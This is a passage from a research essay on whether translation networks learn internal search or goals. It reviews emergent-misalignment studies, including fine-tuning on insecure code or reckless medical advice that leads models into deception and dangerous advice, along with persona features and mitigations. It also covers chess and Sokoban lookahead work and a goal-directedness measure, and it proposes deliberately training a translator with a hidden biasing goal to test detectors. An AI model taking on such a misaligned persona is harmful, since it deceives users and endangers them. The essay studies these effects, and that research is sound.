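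Insecure code has a less dependable effect. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. In the affected runs, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided much of it. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

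All 12 models in a second experiment became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. That result is less surprising, because questions about harm and safety are close to the subject of medical advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) tried to exclude such overlap by dropping every test item from the same field as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on good answers to the same prompts left the scores near zero.

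Some of this variation may come from the method. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so a few of its bad answers may be mistakes. The fine-tuning reached the attention weights in only 16 of the Qwen model's 64 layers, which might explain why it had so little effect. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and susceptibility, contrary to Schreiber and Goldstein. The effect is real, but its strength depends heavily on the model, the data and the training settings.

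### Where the bad behaviour comes from

The best-supported explanation is that the model can already imitate a bad character. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features. One feature became more active after fine-tuning. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

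Training on a narrow task could have a broad effect by strengthening a character the model has already learned. A model trained to give bad car advice can lower its loss by learning thousands of separate errors or by relying more on a character who gives bad advice. The second may take only a small change to the weights, because open-text training has already built the character. But the character also has other habits, which appear when somebody asks about an unrelated topic, such as money.

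Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. Strengthening one of them in a well-behaved Gemma 3 raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features and found villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic or mocking prose. Fine-tuning on these pages mostly made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material caused misalignment in up to about 10% of the models' answers. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character formed in earlier training to the assistant's role, and that question-and-answer pairs do this efficiently.

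Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also point to the earlier training. A model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But the explanation isn't settled. Domingues and colleagues list two rival explanations. The model may pick up the intention that the data imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself. Vetter and colleagues had to use a substitute for the models' real training text, so they couldn't show which documents had created the features.

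### What this means for translators

Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on other tasks, so fine-tuning a general model to translate may change more than how it translates. The translation objective controls the model's outputs for the source texts it covers. On other inputs, the model's behavior depends on what the network already contains and which parts of it the training strengthens.

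The controls used the same kind of loss on the same requests, but with good answers, and showed almost no misalignment. Conditional training on top of a general model is therefore not harmful in itself, and a corpus of accurate translations is much more like the good answers than the bad ones. Real corpora also contain errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, and the feature for the bad character was already more active at 5%. But those answers were wrong by design, and a mismatched sentence pair or a clumsy translation gives a model much less reason to infer a bad character.

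The general examples in a translator's training mixture might offer some protection against misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on harmful advice mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The general instructions that make up 30% of TranslateGemma's mixture, and a much larger share of Tower+'s, serve a different purpose but could have a similar effect. Such misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each.

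Even a badly affected model may not have acquired a goal. A model that suggests a bank robbery in one answer and a dangerous remedy in the next shows a consistent character, and changing one feature alters both kinds of answer, which is good causal evidence that they share a source. But a character can give bad advice without representing any outcome the advice is meant to bring about. The experiments mostly tested single answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would try different ways of reaching the same outcome.

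A translator trained from scratch on sentence pairs lacks most of these ingredients. It has no assistant role for a character to attach to, and the standard test would be uninformative. One of the test prompts is "hey I feel bored", which an English-French translator should simply translate into French. The translator may well have learned something about villains from translated novels and film subtitles, since it has to make a villain's threats sound threatening. But its training has always tied that knowledge to a villain in the source text. Training it on faulty translations might make it translate other texts badly or rudely, which would be a broad effect of a kind, but the experiments on general models don't show how likely that is.

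## Internal planning in networks trained on fixed answers, and how to test translators

A translator trained from scratch on sentence pairs learns to give one fixed answer to each source text. If training on fixed answers discouraged networks from searching internally, the effect should also appear in chess networks, which researchers often train on positions paired with answers worked out by another system. Chess is a demanding test because a good move usually depends on what happens several moves later.

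### Learning chess from an engine's answers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position. Stockfish searches through possible future moves, and it had 50 milliseconds for each evaluation. This gave 15.3 billion training examples, each with a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. They then trained a transformer to predict which of 128 levels the estimate fell into.

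The position and the move almost completely determine this answer, much more than a source text determines its translation. But the answer is the result of a search, so low conditional entropy doesn't make it easy to compute.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memory can't explain the result. Stockfish, with the same time limit as in training, solved 99.8%, so the network had learned a good but imperfect approximation of the search.

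GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, solved 66.5% of the puzzles. It had not trained on billions of evaluated moves, so the comparison can't show which loss better produces planning. But it shows that narrow training on fixed answers can make a network much better than an open-text model at a task that seems to require planning.

Good play doesn't prove internal search, because the network might instead recognise patterns that usually go with good moves. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but not the number of parameters, a 16-layer network solved 81.3% of the puzzles and a 2-layer network 54.7%. More layers would help a network look ahead, but they would also help it recognise complicated patterns, and a 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one. Code outside the network also helped choose each move, by running the network on every legal move and playing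 the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

### Lookahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for lookahead in the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which they studied without the tree search it is normally combined with. The network has 109 million parameters, and its developers had trained it by supervised learning on the results of tree searches by an earlier version. It processes the board's 64 squares the way a language model processes tokens, so researchers can examine its activity for each square separately.

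In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network computes this line in advance, its activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though neither the knight move nor the capture involves h4.

Jenner and colleagues tested this on 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity for the third move's square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares of the first and third moves and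 the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention weight between those squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple probe to read the third move's square from the network's activity. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

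This is strong causal evidence of lookahead in a network trained on fixed answers. But it covers only a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as search requires. They also chose hard puzzles that the network had solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Lookahead doesn't always determine the move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer, but the network ended up choosing another. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Jenner and colleagues' tests still found lookahead in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues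 changed the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that generates such training answers. It gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training answers didn't cause the mistakes. They suggest that the network had learned to play cautiously because caution works in most positions, and that this habit carried over to rare positions where it was wrong. Training on fixed answers had produced both lookahead and a habit that sometimes overrode it.

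### Plans in Sokoban and search in graphs

The evidence for search is stronger in some networks trained by reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

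Simple probes of the network's activity could predict which way the agent would later push a box from each square. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In several examples, the network began with a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate.

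They also changed the agent's plans. In 200 specially designed levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. When they added the probe's pattern for the long path to one layer, the agent took that path and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. Patterns from random probes succeeded about 30% of the time. Changing the route of a box was harder and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time.

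*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can take over. This is much closer to comparing candidates than anything Jenner and colleagues demonstrated in Leela.

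Differences other than training on rewards or fixed answers could explain why researchers found search in the Sokoban networks but only lookahead in Leela's. The Sokoban networks are recurrent, so they run the same layers repeatedly and can keep improving a plan, whereas Leela's network makes one pass through 15 layers. The games and the researchers' methods also differ.

Training on fixed answers can teach a network to search. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are networks of points joined by one-way links. Each transformer received a graph, a starting point and a destination, and learned by supervised training to predict the next point on a path between them. The same task can be posed as a logic problem. Suppose all we know about Alice is that she is a mammal, and we want to prove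 that she can shiver. The rules are that mammals have fur, that animals with fur shed, that mammals are warm-blooded, and that warm-blooded animals can shiver. The right next step is "Alice is warm-blooded", because "Alice has fur" leads only to "Alice sheds".

The result depended on the training examples. Ordinary random graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them failed when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then built graphs in which shortcuts didn't work and every distance was equally common. A six-layer network trained on these became almost perfect. It had learned to store, for each point, the set of other points reachable from it, and each layer joined these sets. If a point can reach a second one in two steps, and the second can reach a third in two more, the next layer can record that the first reaches the third in four.

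Fewer training runs succeeded on larger graphs. Making the networks larger didn't help, and neither did letting them write out intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this for a simplified transformer that learns to tell whether two points are connected. The network learns an exact method if most training graphs are small enough for its number of layers. Training on graphs beyond that limit instead leads it to learn a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has.

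These results contradict the general claim that fixing the output selects against internal search. Search can develop when shortcuts fail and the network has enough layers for it. Ordinary translation seems more like the random graphs than the specially built ones, since most sentences need only a little lookahead and grammatical habits are enough for most of the others.

### Whether the answers come from search

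The chess and graph networks had to predict answers that came from a search or required one. Imitating people is different, even in chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one architecture both for Leela, which learns from search results, and for Maia-3, which predicts the moves people play. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves correctly. The previous best system, Allie, had reached 55.9% with an outside search and 55.7% without it.

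Search made far more difference to solving puzzles in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues:

| Task | Policy network alone | With outside search |
|---|---|---|
| Solving puzzles (AlphaZero) | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Solving puzzles (Leela) | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Predicting human moves (Allie) | 55.7% | 55.9% |

Knowing where a line of play leads seems to help much less with predicting human moves than with finding the best move, although the tasks have different scales and part of the gain on puzzles comes from a second network that the search uses to evaluate positions. The human moves came from fast games, in which players have little time to look ahead, so slower games might give a different result. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) links higher skill levels to greater use of deeper layers. That would make sense if stronger players' moves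 took more computation to predict, but a model can use deeper layers without looking ahead.

Human translators do sometimes search among alternatives. Someone translating a pun may try several versions and keep the best, and even a routine translation may go through several drafts. But a network trained on the final translation benefits from repeating that search only if its result is predictable from the source text. Search is useful for predicting chess moves because two copies of Stockfish with enough time will usually agree on the best move in a position. But two translators choosing between "begin" and "start" may differ because their tastes do, and the network can't work out which word the reference uses by comparing them further.

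Leblond and colleagues' value network also had difficulty predicting BLEU scores without the reference translation. Lookahead should still help where later words restrict earlier ones, as German verbs do, but this requires a plan for one sentence, not a large search.

Distilled translations are more like Stockfish's evaluations than human translations are, because a program has selected them from many candidates. Learning something like that search would therefore help a network more in predicting distilled translations than in predicting human ones.

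### Looking ahead without a goal

A network can search without having a goal of its own. Saparov and colleagues' transformers searched for whatever destination the input specified, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they favoured any destination across graphs.

Leela is a harder case, because its input contains no instruction to win. Its lookahead leads to winning moves in positions it wasn't trained on, which is part of what a goal would do. But Jenner and colleagues found representations of future moves, not of winning as an outcome the network steers towards. Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles are evidence against a simple goal of winning. In 97% of them, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. It made these estimates only when the researchers gave it the resulting positions, so it may not have had them when choosing.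 Still, a system that consistently steered towards winning should lose fewer of the solutions it had already found.

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. It had learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations, which gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. When several moves shared the top rating, the system could start one winning line and then switch to another, which sometimes led to a draw. A player who wanted to win would pick one line and stick to it.

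### Measuring goal-directedness

Tests of lookahead therefore have to be paired with tests of what the lookahead is for. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on behavior, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which makes the test with the mouse and the cheese precise.

The measure starts with a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the supposed goal. A system could pursue the goal competently or poorly, so the measure considers every level of success and, for each, the most random behavior that achieves it. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, this behavior has the form

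$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}},$$

where $\beta$ determines how strongly the choice depends on the goal. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely. If the system's actual behavior is $\pi$ and it has $n$ options, its goal-directedness towards $U$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

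This measure is how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. For longer tasks, it adds up the contributions of all the decisions.

Suppose that cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Let $U$ be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts the right direction with probability $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.8$. With natural logarithms, the score is

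$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior depends just as much on where the cheese is.

The measure can also separate a habit from a goal in translation, provided that the test includes enough situations. Take the supposed goal of making readers think that a mechanic is a man, with $U = 1$ if they think so and 0 if they don't. A masculine noun is enough for this in Italian, but Finnish would need an addition such as a man's name. Suppose that one translator has only the masculine habit, while another pursues the goal in both languages:

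| Translator | Score per choice, Italian only | Score per choice, half Italian and half Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses masculine nouns, never adds a name | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always uses masculine nouns, always adds a man's name in Finnish | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In Italian, the two can't be told apart. Across both languages, the habit produces the outcome only half the time, so the goal predicts the choices of a translator with the habit no better than guessing.

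The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. A utility function that rewarded male mechanics in Italian but not in Finnish would fit the habit perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that a system which always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the highest possible score if the "outcome" is its own actions. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. The outcome has to be something beyond the text, such as what readers come to believe.

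A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal, because the researchers may have measured the wrong outcome. This is a particular problem for translation, because the source text leaves fewer choices that could reveal a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small grid world, and it may be impractical to compute for large systems. The measure also describes behavior in the situations tested, so an accidental pattern can look like a goal until the situation changes. They suggest that studying a network's internals could eventually avoid this problem.

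### A matched experiment for translators

The studies of chess, Sokoban and graphs leave open how much difference the source text makes to a translator. The following experiment is a proposal for measuring this. It would use networks of the same design and size, trained on the same human translations:

| Network | Text it receives | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| With source | The matching source, then the translation so far | Predicting the human translation |
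| Without source | An unrelated source, then the translation so far | Predicting the human translation |
| With reward | The matching source, then its own words so far | A high score from a quality metric |

The unrelated source keeps the amount of text and computation equal but contains nothing useful about the translation, so the network has to learn to predict the target language without it. Reward training would start from the network trained with the matching source, because a network with random weights would almost never write a translation worth rewarding. Researchers would also have to continue supervised training on a copy of that network for the same number of steps, so that extra training alone couldn't explain a difference.

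To test for lookahead, researchers could return to "An accident happened yesterday". The German translation can end in "passiert" or "ereignet", and that choice determines whether its second word is "ist" or "hat". If a network has selected the verb before it writes the second word, a probe should identify the verb from the network's activity. Replacing the representation of "passiert" with that of "ereignet" should then change "ist" to "hat". The example is useful because the English leaves the choice of verb open. In a network that has access to the English sentence, a probe could identify most later words from the meaning that sentence gives, even if the network had planned nothing.

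As a control, researchers could give a second probe only the network's input text, as Bush and colleagues did. They should also compare the networks on sentences where both choose an auxiliary that fits the verb they later write, because the network with the source will predict much better overall. Evidence of search would also have to show that the network represents both verbs and switches between them when another part of the sentence makes one unsuitable.

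A second set of tests would look for consistent leanings in free choices, such as the gender of a mechanic when the source doesn't state it. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, but a translator that has learned word frequencies will always beat random guessing. If 95% of such mechanics are men in the training translations and a network reproduces this rate exactly, it scores about 0.49. Replacing $1/n$ in the formula with the training frequencies lowers the score to 0, because the supposed goal predicts nothing that the frequencies don't. If a leaning remained after this correction, and the network expressed it through different means in different languages, that would be a good reason to look for a represented outcome inside the network.

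Researchers could then give all three networks nonsense to translate, which removes any useful source. The output of the network trained without a useful source shows what the target language's statistics produce by themselves. If the network trained with the source writes similar text, those statistics are enough to explain its output. If the reward-trained network instead keeps returning to one theme, it might have a goal, or it might be repeating a phrase to which the metric gives too high a score. Changing the language or blocking the phrase would help to distinguish these explanations, since a system with a goal should find another way to reach the same outcome.

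The arguments about the losses suggest that the two supervised networks will plan short phrases to a similar extent, and that the reward-trained network will plan somewhat more because it has to continue from its own words. A large difference between the supervised networks would show that having a source matters more than those arguments suggest. If only the reward-trained network differed, that would show that the change of objective matters more than having a source.

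Finding no goal would mean little unless the tests could detect one. Researchers should deliberately train another translator to make readers think that mechanics are men, by whatever means each language allows, and check that the tests detect that goal. They should also repeat every training run with several random starting weights, because Saparov and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same experiment. Training a further network on translations selected by an outside search would test whether learning from such answers makes a network more likely to search.

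All the networks would learn from translated documents, so the experiment would isolate the effect of the source but not that of open text's greater variety. It would also provide little evidence about translators built from general language models, which may already plan before translation training begins. Starting all three networks from the same general model would be closer to current practice, but the experiment would then measure how translation training changes an existing model.
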